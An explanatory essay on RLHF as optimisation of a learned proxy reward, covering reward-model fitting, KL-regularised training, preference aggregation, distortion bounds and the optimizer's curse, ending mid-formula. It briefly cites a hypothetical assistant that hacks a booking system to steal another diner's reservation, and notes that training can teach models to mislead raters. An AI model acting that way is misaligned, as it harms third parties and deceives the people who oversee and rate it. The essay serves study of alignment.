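# RLHF as optimisation of a proxy: the gap between learned reward and true human utility, seen from operations research

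## How RLHF turns human comparisons into an objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its output. People mark the better response in each of many pairs. A second model learns to predict these judgements and gives any response a score, and further training then adjusts the first model so that its responses score highly. The method came to public notice with ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with it in 2022, and is now a common stage in building large language models.

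The score is an estimate based on a limited number of judgements about a limited range of responses, yet training uses it as the objective. Operations research, which uses mathematical models to choose among courses of action, dealt with decisions based on estimates long before language models existed. A retailer or an airline, for example, rarely knows what a plan will be worth and has to work from an estimate. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) treat RLHF as such a decision in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The developer selects a model's behaviour by its estimated reward, but the model's real performance depends on preferences that nobody observes directly.

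### Collecting comparisons

Some goals are easy to write down. In chess, a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position captures what the player wants (Van Roy, 2025, *Reward Learning*). Helpfulness has no comparable formula, but people can often recognise a helpful answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, note that comparing two answers is usually much easier than writing an ideal one. Lambert (2026), in a textbook also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cites as the approach's primary reference a 2017 experiment in which people chose between stretches of play in Atari video games.

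With language models, the process starts from a model trained on a very large corpus to predict text. Developers first fine-tune it on example answers so that it responds to a request instead of merely continuing the text. Lambert puts the number of examples at about 10,000 for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, whose training method became the template. A policy π is the model treated as a probability distribution over complete responses, where π(y | x) is the probability of response y given prompt x. The fine-tuned model usually serves as the reference policy, π₀.

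Next, the developers sample several responses to the same prompt and ask people to compare them. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, describe a student who wants help with an email to a professor about a late assignment. One response offers a polite apology with a new date. The other advises the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it. The annotator prefers the first, and the developers add the prompt, the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l to the dataset as one entry. This basic format doesn't record how much better the first response was. InstructGPT's reward model learned from comparisons on 33,000 prompts.

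### Fitting the reward model

To get from such entries to a score, one needs an assumption about how people's choices depend on the value of what they see. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a reward r(x, y) and sets

P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

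The logistic function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, the annotator picks either with probability 0.5. A difference of 1 raises the chance of picking the higher-reward response to about 0.73, and a difference of 3 raises it to about 0.95. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula from random utility, an older idea in the study of choice. In this model, a person perceives the value of each response as its reward plus some random noise, and picks whichever looks better at that moment. If the noise terms are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the Bradley–Terry formula follows exactly.

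The reward model is a network that computes r. Developers commonly take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and attach one that produces a single number. They then adjust its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which for N comparisons means maximising

(1/N) · Σᵢ log σ( r(xᵢ, y_w,ᵢ) − r(xᵢ, y_l,ᵢ) ).

The fitted function is the proxy reward, r̂. The likelihood depends only on differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to every response's reward does not change it. A score of 3 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the score of another response to the same prompt. The basic model also assumes that all annotators share one reward function, which Liu and colleagues regard as unrealistic for most datasets.

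### Training the policy against the score

The reward model now stands in for the annotators, who could never keep up with the number of responses that training generates. One could simply look for the policy with the highest average r̂. The trouble is that the reward model has seen only certain kinds of response, and a policy free to move anywhere may find odd ones that score well for bad reasons. The standard objective therefore subtracts a charge for moving away from the reference policy:

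maximise over π: E[ r̂(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ ).

Here E is the average over prompts and over the responses that π gives to them. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained policy's distribution has moved from the reference policy's. For one prompt,

KL( π ‖ π₀ ) = Σ_y π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ),

and the objective averages this quantity over prompts. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows large when π often gives responses that π₀ would hardly ever have given.

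This problem has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r̂(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof takes a line of algebra: for any policy π, the objective at prompt x equals β · log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π* ). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at its best, zero, only when π equals π*. In words, training keeps the reference policy's distribution and reweights it, multiplying the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

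The coefficient β sets the penalty for drift, in units of reward. If one response scores β higher than another, its odds against the other rise by a factor of e, about 2.7, relative to their odds under π₀. With a large β, the scores have little effect and the policy stays near π₀. As β approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the top-scoring response. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses, A, B and C, with scores of 1, 2 and 5, where the reference policy gives C only once in a hundred times.

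| Policy | Chance of A (score 1) | Chance of B (score 2) | Chance of C (score 5) | Average proxy reward | KL from π₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy π₀ | 60.0% | 39.0% | 1.0% | 1.43 | 0 |
| Trained, β = 5 | 54.6% | 43.4% | 2.0% | 1.51 | 0.01 |
| Trained, β = 1 | 27.2% | 48.1% | 24.7% | 2.47 | 0.68 |
| Trained, β = 0.5 | 1.8% | 8.7% | 89.5% | 4.67 | 3.83 |

At β = 0.5, the average proxy reward of 4.67 depends almost entirely on C's score of 5. That score may be the least reliable of the three, because the reference policy rarely produces C and annotators have probably seen few responses like it. If the score is right, the policy has improved enormously, but the average would be 4.67 even if the score were wrong. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure may stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

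Developers cannot compute Z(x) because real prompts have too many possible responses, so they approximate the solution by sampling. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) draws responses from the current policy, raises the probability of those that score higher than a second network predicted, and limits the size of each update. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the second network and compares each response with others to the same prompt. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), this roughly halves the memory and computation needed for training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead starts from the exact solution and solves it for the reward. This gives β · log( π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) plus a term that is the same for every response to a prompt, so developers can substitute the expression into the Bradley–Terry formula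 and fit the policy directly to the comparisons. DPO has no separate reward model, but it still assumes that a single hidden score explains people's choices.

Best-of-n is the simplest form of the same selection and needs no training of the policy. It draws n responses from a policy, scores each with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. In the example above, a single draw from π₀ yields C 1% of the time. The chance of drawing C at least once is about 10% with ten draws and about 63% with a hundred, and whenever C is drawn, best-of-n returns it. Raising n, like lowering β, therefore puts more weight on the scores and less on what the reference policy would usually produce.

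### The same problem in the terms of operations research

An optimisation problem in operations research has a decision variable (the thing to choose), a feasible set (the permitted choices) and an objective (the value assigned to each choice). When the objective is uncertain, one has to distinguish the estimated objective from the true one. A shop ordering bread for the next day faces a small problem of this kind.

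| Element | Shop ordering bread | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Past sales | Human comparisons of responses |
| Decision variable | Number of loaves to order | Policy π |
| Feasible set | Orders that the budget and shelves allow | Set Π of policies open to the developer |
| Estimated objective | Profit if demand matches the forecast | Average proxy reward r̂ |
| Unknown true objective | Profit at the demand that actually occurs | Average true utility r* |

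Suppose a loaf costs a shop £1 and sells for £3, and unsold loaves go to waste. From past sales, the owner forecasts a demand for 100 loaves, orders 100 and expects a profit of £200. Only 70 are sold, so the profit is £110 (£210 in sales less £100 in costs), when an order of 70 would have earned £140. The £30 shortfall came from the forecast, which the owner treated as fact when choosing the order. The optimisation itself was correct, since 100 loaves is the best order for a demand of 100.

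This is the "estimate, then optimise" pattern, in which one fits a model of the unknown quantity to data and then solves the problem as though the model were exact. Liu and colleagues describe the RLHF objective as "first estimated from data and then optimized". Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, finds the two halves in different research traditions. Economists who estimate demand or preferences put most of their effort into recovering the objective, and the best policy follows almost as a by-product. Engineers in control and reinforcement learning typically take the objective as given and put their effort into computing the policy. RLHF combines the two steps, and the link between them is a weak point because the second has no built-in measure of how reliable the first one's estimate is. A more cautious shopkeeper would plan for a range of demands, and robust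 optimisation offers methods for doing the same with rewards.

RLHF is harder than ordering bread in one respect, because training changes the responses that the reward model has to score, and the model's accuracy varies with those responses. Wang and colleagues call the error "decision-dependent" for this reason. A reward model can predict annotators' choices well on responses from π₀ and still do badly on those that the trained policy produces. The bread forecast is about as good for an order of 70 loaves as for an order of 100, because the number on the shelf has little effect on how many people want bread that morning.

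### RLHF beside newer sources of reward

By 2026 RLHF had become one part of post-training, as developers call the work that follows initial training on text. Lambert divides post-training into fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences (which includes RLHF), and a newer stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Post-training still uses human preferences. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, for example, lists human-preference data among that model's post-training material.

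RLVR departs most clearly from the learned reward. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as keeping the RLHF objective but replacing the reward model with a deterministic check, which gives a positive reward for a correct answer and zero otherwise. It suits mathematics and programming, where a program can compare the answer with a known solution or run the code against tests, so no one has to estimate a reward from noisy judgements. The check is still a proxy for what people want, and Liu and colleagues observe that it usually captures a narrow notion of quality, leaving out tone and safety, for example. They see RLVR as a complement to RLHF. Lambert reports that the last training stage of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that made RLVR famous, combined the two, using checkable rewards for reasoning problems and reward models for general preferences.

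Reinforcement learning from AI feedback differs from RLHF only in the annotator. A language model compares the responses, sometimes using a written list of principles, and developers fit a reward model to its choices or train the policy on them directly. This is far cheaper than human annotation, but it adds a second approximation, because the reward model approximates the AI's judgements, which in turn approximate human ones.

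Rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria for a good response, fall between a check and an opinion. A language model judges the response on each criterion, and a formula combines the marks into one reward. This extends training to open-ended tasks, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that the reward then depends strongly on the quality of the judge. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a later DeepSeek model, describes using rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, DeepSeek has replaced the conventional reward model, which gives a single score, with rubrics and a generative reward model, a language model that reasons about a response before grading it. The network being trained is also the grader, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. DeepSeek reports that this needs only a small set of human annotations.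 The reward on these tasks is still a learned proxy, and because the same network writes and grades, it may well miss its own mistakes when grading.

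## What the learned reward is a proxy for

In the bread example, the forecast stood in for a definite number, the number of people who wanted bread that day. It is harder to say what a reward model's score stands in for, because "true utility" can mean at least four things, and these sometimes rank the same two responses differently.

### Four meanings of true utility

The narrowest target for the learned reward is a rater's judgement without the noise. If a rater could judge the same pair of responses afresh a thousand times, the noise would average out and leave the rater's settled opinion, including any mistake the rater makes every time. That opinion also depends on what the rater is asked. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that raters normally assess a response against a given standard, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, rather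 than say which response they would want for themselves.

The person who sent the prompt may value a response differently than a paid annotator does. Wang and colleagues write r*_u(x, y) for the value that user u places on response y to prompt x. An annotator comparing two answers about a visa application doesn't need the visa, and may well prefer the more pleasant answer to the more complete one.

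Users can also be wrong about what they have received. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, imagines a user asking an AI model to book a table at a full restaurant. The model hacks the booking system and replaces somebody else's name with the user's. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs up, but would probably object on learning how the model got it. The user's informed judgement is the one they would make if they knew the relevant facts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see informed judgement as a partial solution. It works well when a preference changes because the person has learned something. It helps less when someone's values drift, or adapt to an addictive or oppressive environment, because then neither the earlier nor the later preference is better informed.

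The broadest meaning is an average over a population of users:

r*(x, y) = E_u[ r*_u(x, y) ].

Wang and colleagues take this as the target. The formula works equally well with users' current judgements and with informed ones, so anyone who uses it still has to choose between them. It also simplifies the decision, because the average utility that a policy gives to all users equals its utility under the mean reward. Two populations with the same mean reward therefore have the same best policy, however much the people in them disagree. This depends on the decision to average, and a developer who cared most about the worst-served users would need to know the whole spread of opinion.

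### What the average presupposes

Averaging users' judgements requires each judgement to be a number. The usual justification for treating them as numbers is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Suppose a person can rank any two gambles or call them equal, the rankings never run in a circle, and they meet two further conditions on how probabilities combine. Then there is a utility function u such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected u. The theorem doesn't fix the zero or the unit of u, just as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

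The choice of unit for utility doesn't matter for one person, but it does matter when averaging across people. Multiplying Ann's utilities by ten leaves her choices unchanged but makes her count ten times as much in r*. The average therefore requires that people's utilities be comparable, so that one unit for Ann is worth the same as one unit for Ben. Their separate rankings cannot establish this.

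A 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi gives the averaging some support. If every individual and the group's decision-maker meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and share the same beliefs about probabilities, and the decision-maker prefers whatever everyone prefers, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, reasoning that someone who did not know which person they would turn out to be should give each possibility the same probability.

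The average also depends on who the raters are and when they give their ratings. Raters are rarely a random sample of users, and a system also affects people who don't use it. In Dragan's example, the diner who lost the table may never have used the model. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, add that reinforcement learning assumes a reward function returns the same value each time, whereas people's preferences drift, sometimes while they are labelling a long run of examples.

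### What comparisons can and cannot fix

Even if all these premises hold and a single rater supplies unlimited comparisons, the comparisons reveal only differences in reward, which leaves one additive constant undetermined for each prompt. If both answers to a prompt are terrible, the rater still picks one, and the data may look just like data on two excellent answers. Liu and colleagues note that developers therefore either impose a normalisation or read the scores only as comparisons.

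The missing constant does not affect training, since it adds the same amount to every policy's score. It does not affect regret either, because regret is the difference between the utilities of two choices, and the constant cancels. Disappointment is the score of a choice minus its true utility, so it can be measured only if the two scales share a zero.

The unit of utility is a harder problem. Suppose that a rater chooses response y over y′ with probability σ( κ · (u(y) − u(y′)) ), where κ measures how reliably the rater picks the better one. (Much of the literature writes β for κ, but β already denotes the KL penalty.) Comparisons determine only the product of κ and the difference in utility. A rater who chooses A 95% of the time may prefer it by 3 units with κ = 1, or by 1 unit with κ = 3. The basic model sets κ to 1 for everybody, which makes the noise the unit of measurement. The model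 therefore assumes how different raters' utilities compare, because the data can't distinguish a careless rater with strong preferences from a careful rater with weak ones.

Even the relative size of two differences depends on the assumed noise. Suppose raters choose A over B 73% of the time and C over D 99.9% of the time. Logistic noise and the normally distributed noise of the older Thurstone–Mosteller model both fit these two frequencies perfectly, but the second difference is 6.9 times the first under logistic noise and 5.0 times the first under normal noise.

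### Three errors that come before optimisation

A gap between r̂ and r* exists before anyone trains a policy. To see what it consists of, let r̄ be the average of the raters' noise-free judgements, and let r_∞ be the reward that a fully flexible model would learn from unlimited comparisons by the same raters. Once the constants for each prompt match,

r̂ − r* = ( r̄ − r* ) + ( r_∞ − r̄ ) + ( r̂ − r_∞ ).

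The terms on the right are, in order, the errors of elicitation, aggregation and estimation. The equation is true by construction, but it is useful because the errors have different remedies.

Elicitation error arises when raters consistently reward the wrong things. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, looked for it by varying how confident an answer sounded. They told language models to write product descriptions, news summaries and how-to guides that sounded either assertive or cautious, and did not show the raters these instructions. One group of crowdworkers marked factual errors and another scored overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers then carefully checked a subset of the answers themselves.

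| Style of answer | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors where the researchers found the most. Quality scores also rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68), but this doesn't show that tone caused the higher scores, since good answers may sound more assured. The researchers checked about 300 answers, roughly 60 for each of five styles, so their percentages are imprecise, but the difference between 2.2% and 24.6% is far too large to be due to sampling error.

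The likely reason is effort. Anyone can hear an assured tone at once, but checking a fact takes time. In a separate test, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall quality score. Refusing a reasonable request cost an answer the most, and factual errors counted for much less. They suggest that trained, well-motivated annotators would reduce the problem. Collecting more judgements from the same crowdworkers would not, because they would go on making the same mistake. (Training can also teach a model to mislead its raters, which is a further problem.)

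Estimation error comes from limited data, and it is the only one of the three errors that more comparisons of the same kind can shrink. For n independent comparisons of one pair, the fitted difference in reward has a standard error of about 1 / √( n · p · (1 − p) ), where p is the chance that a rater picks the first response. Four times as many comparisons halve the standard error. Real datasets seldom repeat a pair, so the network has to generalise from similar responses, and it does so worst where there are few of them.

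Even a perfect reward model would sometimes disagree with people, so the size of the gap can't be read directly from the agreement rate, which Lambert and colleagues put at roughly 60% to 75% in work from 2020 to 2022. When two responses differ by 1 unit of utility, a rater who follows the Bradley–Terry model picks the better one only 73% of the time, and no model can predict when the rater will pick the other.

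### How pooling can reverse the answer

Aggregation error arises because developers fit one reward to the pooled choices of people who disagree. Suppose 60% of users prefer response A to response B by 3 units and the other 40% prefer B by 9 units. Everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model with κ = 1, all raters are users, and nobody is mistaken.

| Group | Share of users | Preference | Chance of choosing A |
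|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 60% | A by 3 | 95.3% |
| Minority | 40% | B by 9 | 0.01% |
| Everyone | 100% | B by 1.8 on average | 57.2% |

B has the higher mean utility, by 0.4 × 9 − 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, but A wins about 57% of the pooled comparisons. The reward difference that fits this split is log(0.572 / 0.428), or about 0.29 in favour of A, so the reward model scores A higher even though A is worse on average.

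This happens because the logistic curve is steep near zero and almost flat further out. If the minority preferred B by only 3 units, A would win 59% of comparisons. At 9 units A wins 57%, and at 9,000 units it would still win 57%. People who already choose B every time cannot show in a comparison that they care even more. Mean utility, however, is higher for B once the minority's preference exceeds 4.5 units.

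More data can make a developer confident in the wrong answer. With 100 comparisons, a 95% confidence interval for the fitted difference runs from about −0.1 to 0.7, which includes zero, so a careful developer would hesitate. With 10,000, it runs from 0.25 to 0.33, which excludes zero.

A better way of fitting the reward model would not help if each person makes only one comparison. A population in which everybody prefers A by 0.29 units would also choose A 57% of the time, producing data identical to the divided population's, even though A is the better choice for the first population and B for the divided one. Repeated comparisons by the same people could distinguish the two, since in the divided population some raters would nearly always choose A and others nearly always B. Standard reward modelling discards that information by pooling comparisons anonymously.

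### Reward learning as a voting rule

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what pooling does in general. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but does not reach the reward model, such as who the rater was. With unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, they prove, the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda count. This is the average chance that a response wins against the alternatives:

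BC(y) = average over the other responses y′ of P( y preferred to y′ ).

Training against a learned reward resembles holding an election under a voting rule that the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century. It therefore shares the rule's oddities.

Adding a third response to the comparisons can change which of the other two gets the higher reward. Suppose that 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, that 40% rank them B, C, A, and that everyone always chooses according to their ranking. A beats B in 60% of comparisons, so with only those two in the data, A gets the higher reward. With C included, A still wins 60% of its comparisons, but B wins 40% against A and all of them against C, which averages 70%. B now gets the higher reward, although no rater's preference between A and B has changed. If the majority also feels more strongly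 about A and B than the minority does, A has the higher mean utility, but the reward model still puts B first. The learned reward therefore depends partly on which other responses the developers included.

Borda count and mean utility agree if each person's departures from the mean are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for every response (with a mild restriction on its shape). Disagreement about any pair is then symmetric around its average. In the 60/40 example it is asymmetric, because the average preference is 1.8 for B, and the majority departs from that by 4.8 towards A while the minority departs by 7.2 towards B. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of mean utilities from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data.

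The paper illustrates the danger with an imaginary chatbot for college applicants. Most of its raters come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often, which spares the majority a small annoyance but may prevent a poorer student from affording college. However, Borda count is not always worse than averaging. It gives less weight to extreme preferences, and the paper accepts that catering to the people with the most extreme ones could be quite dangerous.

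Hidden context also shows up in real data. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset combines comparisons of how helpful responses are with comparisons of how harmless they are, and a standard reward model's input does not include which of the two the rater was judging. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted models that estimate a distribution of utilities for each response. The responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two together. The researchers also tested reward models on prompts designed to defeat safety training. A standard model trained on both kinds of data scored the unsafe answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained on the harmlessness data alone.

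### How bad the loss can be

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, quantify the loss from aggregation. They give every user a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and assume that all users choose according to the Bradley–Terry model with the same κ. The distortion of a training method is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could reach, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means that the method always achieves the highest possible average utility, while 2 means that it may achieve only half of it. The definition assumes unlimited data, so it excludes estimation error.

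If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(κ / 2) · (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ))

when there are many possible responses. For RLHF without a KL limit, the distortion is strictly higher than this, approaches at least κ when κ is large, and never exceeds the square of the expression.

| κ | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion that any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL limit |
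|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The loss grows as people become more reliable. When choices are noisy, the frequency of a choice carries information about how strongly people feel, but a person who always picks the better response makes the same choice whether the difference is slight or enormous.

The proof of the lower limit uses a population in which every response wins exactly half of its comparisons. A small minority values one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the majority values the special response at 0 and all others at some tiny amount. If κ = 5 and the tiny amount is 0.01, the minority has to be about 2.5% of the population. The special response then has an average utility of about 0.025, against about 0.010 for the others, but nothing in the data identifies it. The ratio is 2.5, yet the absolute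 loss is only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a high distortion can coexist with a small loss. The absolute loss is larger in the 60/40 example. On the same scale, with κ = 9 and each group's less preferred response set to 0, B has an average utility of 0.4 and A only 0.2.

A KL limit can make RLHF much worse. Gölz and colleagues construct cases in which RLHF's distortion grows exponentially with κ. A response that the reference policy almost never gives dominates the comparison data, so the reward model fits it well at the expense of two others that raters seldom compare with each other. The KL limit then keeps the policy away from the well-fitted response, leaving it to choose between the other two. If developers also select the pairs in a correlated way, the distortion can exceed any bound that depends on κ alone. These constructions need comparison data that differ sharply from what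 the reference policy produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match, which is closer to the standard recipe of comparing the reference policy's own samples.

Nash learning from human feedback is an alternative method that uses no reward score. The goal is a policy that wins, on average, at least half of its comparisons against every other policy within the KL limit. Its distortion equals the lower bound, with or without a KL limit, so the method removes the part of the loss that comes from compressing disagreement into one score. The rest of the loss remains because the comparisons lack the information needed to remove it.

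Knowing something about the users can help further. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one policy that can respond differently to different groups, and prove that in the long run it meets the same limit for every group, even when groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person for training and evaluating it on held-out ratings. Average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning, so that group got roughly 93% of the benefit of its best option instead of 78%. In the 60/40 example, a policy that recognised the groups could give A to the majority and B to the minority, reaching an average utility of 0.6 instead of B's 0.4. This approach still relies on a common κ for everyone, which is another form of the earlier premise about comparing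 people.

### If no such utility function exists

All of this assumes that people have an r*_u, which some critics deny. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a person may have no preference between two options without finding them equally good. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. If the two were exactly equal, an extra £100 a year in the second country would decide the choice, but for most people it surely would not. Experiments confirm that people have such incomplete preferences, which violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.

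A reward model cannot represent incomparability. Suppose raters split evenly between two incomparable responses, A and B. They also split evenly between B and a slightly improved A, but choose the improved A over the original 90% of the time. The even splits require all three responses to have the same reward, while the 90% preference requires the improved A's reward to be about 2.2 higher than the original's. No reward function fits all three results, so the fitted function will be a compromise that matches nobody's view.

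Critics also doubt that preferences are basic enough to be a target. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct them from reasons and values, often at the moment of choosing. Lambert and colleagues trace RLHF's assumptions to philosophy, economics and control theory. These include the long-disputed assumptions that preferences exist, can be measured and can be combined across people. In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of the 2026 textbook, Lambert mentions behavioural economists who see preferences more as a convenient tool for describing habits, duties and social norms than as a fact about what people value. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that most AI researchers have adopted revealed preference, the economic theory that one can infer people's values from their behaviour, without considering alternatives.

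These criticisms are strong objections to treating r* as an exact number, but weaker objections to the idea of a gap, which needs only a partial ranking of responses. If some responses are better than others all things considered, the proxy is wrong wherever it scores the worse of two ranked responses higher, even if other pairs have no ranking. For example, an honest "there are no tables left" is better than a stolen reservation, and a correct answer in a hesitant tone is better than a confident falsehood, whether or not anyone can say by how much.

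The error can be given as a range by working out the loss under every utility function that agrees with the partial ranking. If the smallest loss is 2 units and the largest is 5, the gap lies between 2 and 5. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend representations of this kind, including utilities that are intervals and rewards with several components. They also accept a single score for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people readily trade one consideration against another. For general-purpose assistants, they would replace preferences with an agreed standard of what a good assistant does. A learned reward would then be a proxy for that standard.

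The reply is weaker where people disagree. If one response counts as better only when everyone prefers it, then neither A nor B is better in the 60/40 example, and choosing A is not a mistake. Calling it a mistake requires comparing utility between people, though the comparison need not be exact. If a unit of utility for the minority is worth w units for the majority, B is better on average whenever 0.4 × 9 × w > 0.6 × 3, or w > 0.5.

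## Why the best-scoring choice disappoints

Suppose a developer has removed the elicitation and aggregation errors, leaving only estimation error, and that this error averages zero. The score of any response chosen before scoring is then right on average, but the score of whichever response comes top is still too high on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper for decision analysts, who estimate the value of several projects and recommend the one with the highest estimate.

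### The optimizer's curse

Let n options have true values μ₁, …, μₙ and estimates V₁, …, Vₙ, and let every estimate be unbiased, meaning that Vₖ averages μₖ over repeated estimation. Call the option with the highest estimate i and the option with the highest true value j. Then

Vᵢ − μᵢ ≥ Vᵢ − μⱼ ≥ Vⱼ − μⱼ.

The first inequality holds because no option is worth more than j, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than i. The right-hand side averages zero, since j depends only on the true values and its estimate is unbiased. The left-hand side therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero if errors can ever change the choice. This average can exceed zero even though each option's estimate is unbiased, because an option is more likely to be chosen as i when its value is overestimated.

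To show the size of the effect, Smith and Winkler took options that are all worth zero and gave their estimates independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1. The highest of three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision-maker expects 0.85 and gets zero. With four options the figure is 1.03, and with ten it is 1.54. The growth then slows, and a thousand options give 3.24, only about twice the figure for ten. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on best-of-n, gives the standard result that the average maximum of n such errors never exceeds √(2 log n) and approaches it for large n.

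Disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good, because a large gap between options makes a wrong choice less likely. The 2006 paper also gave figures for three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, but these came from a faulty simulation, and Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced them in a correction.

| Separation Δ (in standard deviations of the error) | Chance of choosing the best option | Overestimate, 2006 paper | Overestimate, corrected |
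|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The correction matters in practice because a decision-maker who picks the best option 73% of the time still overestimates its value by about half a standard deviation. The old figures still appear, for example in Ben-Haim (2019), *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*.

The curse comes from errors that differ between options, not from errors they all share. Suppose two options have equal value and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the higher estimate is 0.5 too high on average. If the two errors are always the same, the average overestimate is zero. A reward model that overrates every response to a prompt by the same amount therefore doesn't add to the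 curse.

### Disappointment and regret

Two quantities describe how a choice y made with an estimated objective can go wrong:

disappointment = r̂(y) − r*(y)

regret = (highest r* among the available choices) − r*(y).

Disappointment is how far a choice's result falls short of its estimate, while regret is how far it falls short of the best available option. (Ben-Haim uses "regret" for the first.) The shop that ordered 100 loaves expected £200 and made £110, so its disappointment was £90. The best order would have earned £30 more, which was the shop's regret. In Smith and Winkler's example of three worthless options, disappointment averages 0.85, but regret is always zero because no other choice would have been better.

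Suppose that in best-of-n sampling, each response's score is the sum of its true utility and an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Responses drawn | Average proxy score of the winner | Average true utility | Disappointment | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0.73 |
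| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 0.95 |

The score of a single response has a standard deviation of √2, so the highest of ten scores averages √2 × 1.54 = 2.18. Utility and error contribute equally to scores, so on average half of that 2.18 is utility, and the highest-scoring response is worth 1.09. The response with the highest utility among the ten is worth 1.54 on average, so the regret is 1.54 − 1.09 = 0.45.

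Disappointment and regret both grow with n, but so does true utility. A developer who takes the best of 1,000 gets much less utility than the score predicts, but still more than from the best of ten. *The optimizer’s curse*, a 2026 post on a Columbia University statistics blog, likewise stresses that the problem is an over-optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. The curse alone therefore cannot explain over-optimisation, in which true utility falls. There must be some further cause, such as heavy-tailed errors, which produce extreme values far more often than normally distributed errors do.

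Training with a KL penalty also splits the average proxy reward equally between utility and error. If utility and error have these distributions under π₀, the optimal policy has an average proxy reward of 2/β and an average true utility of 1/β. Lowering β raises both and widens the gap between them.

The even split comes from giving utility and error the same spread. If true utility has variance s² and the error has variance e², the real share of the winner's advantage is

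h = s² / (s² + e²),

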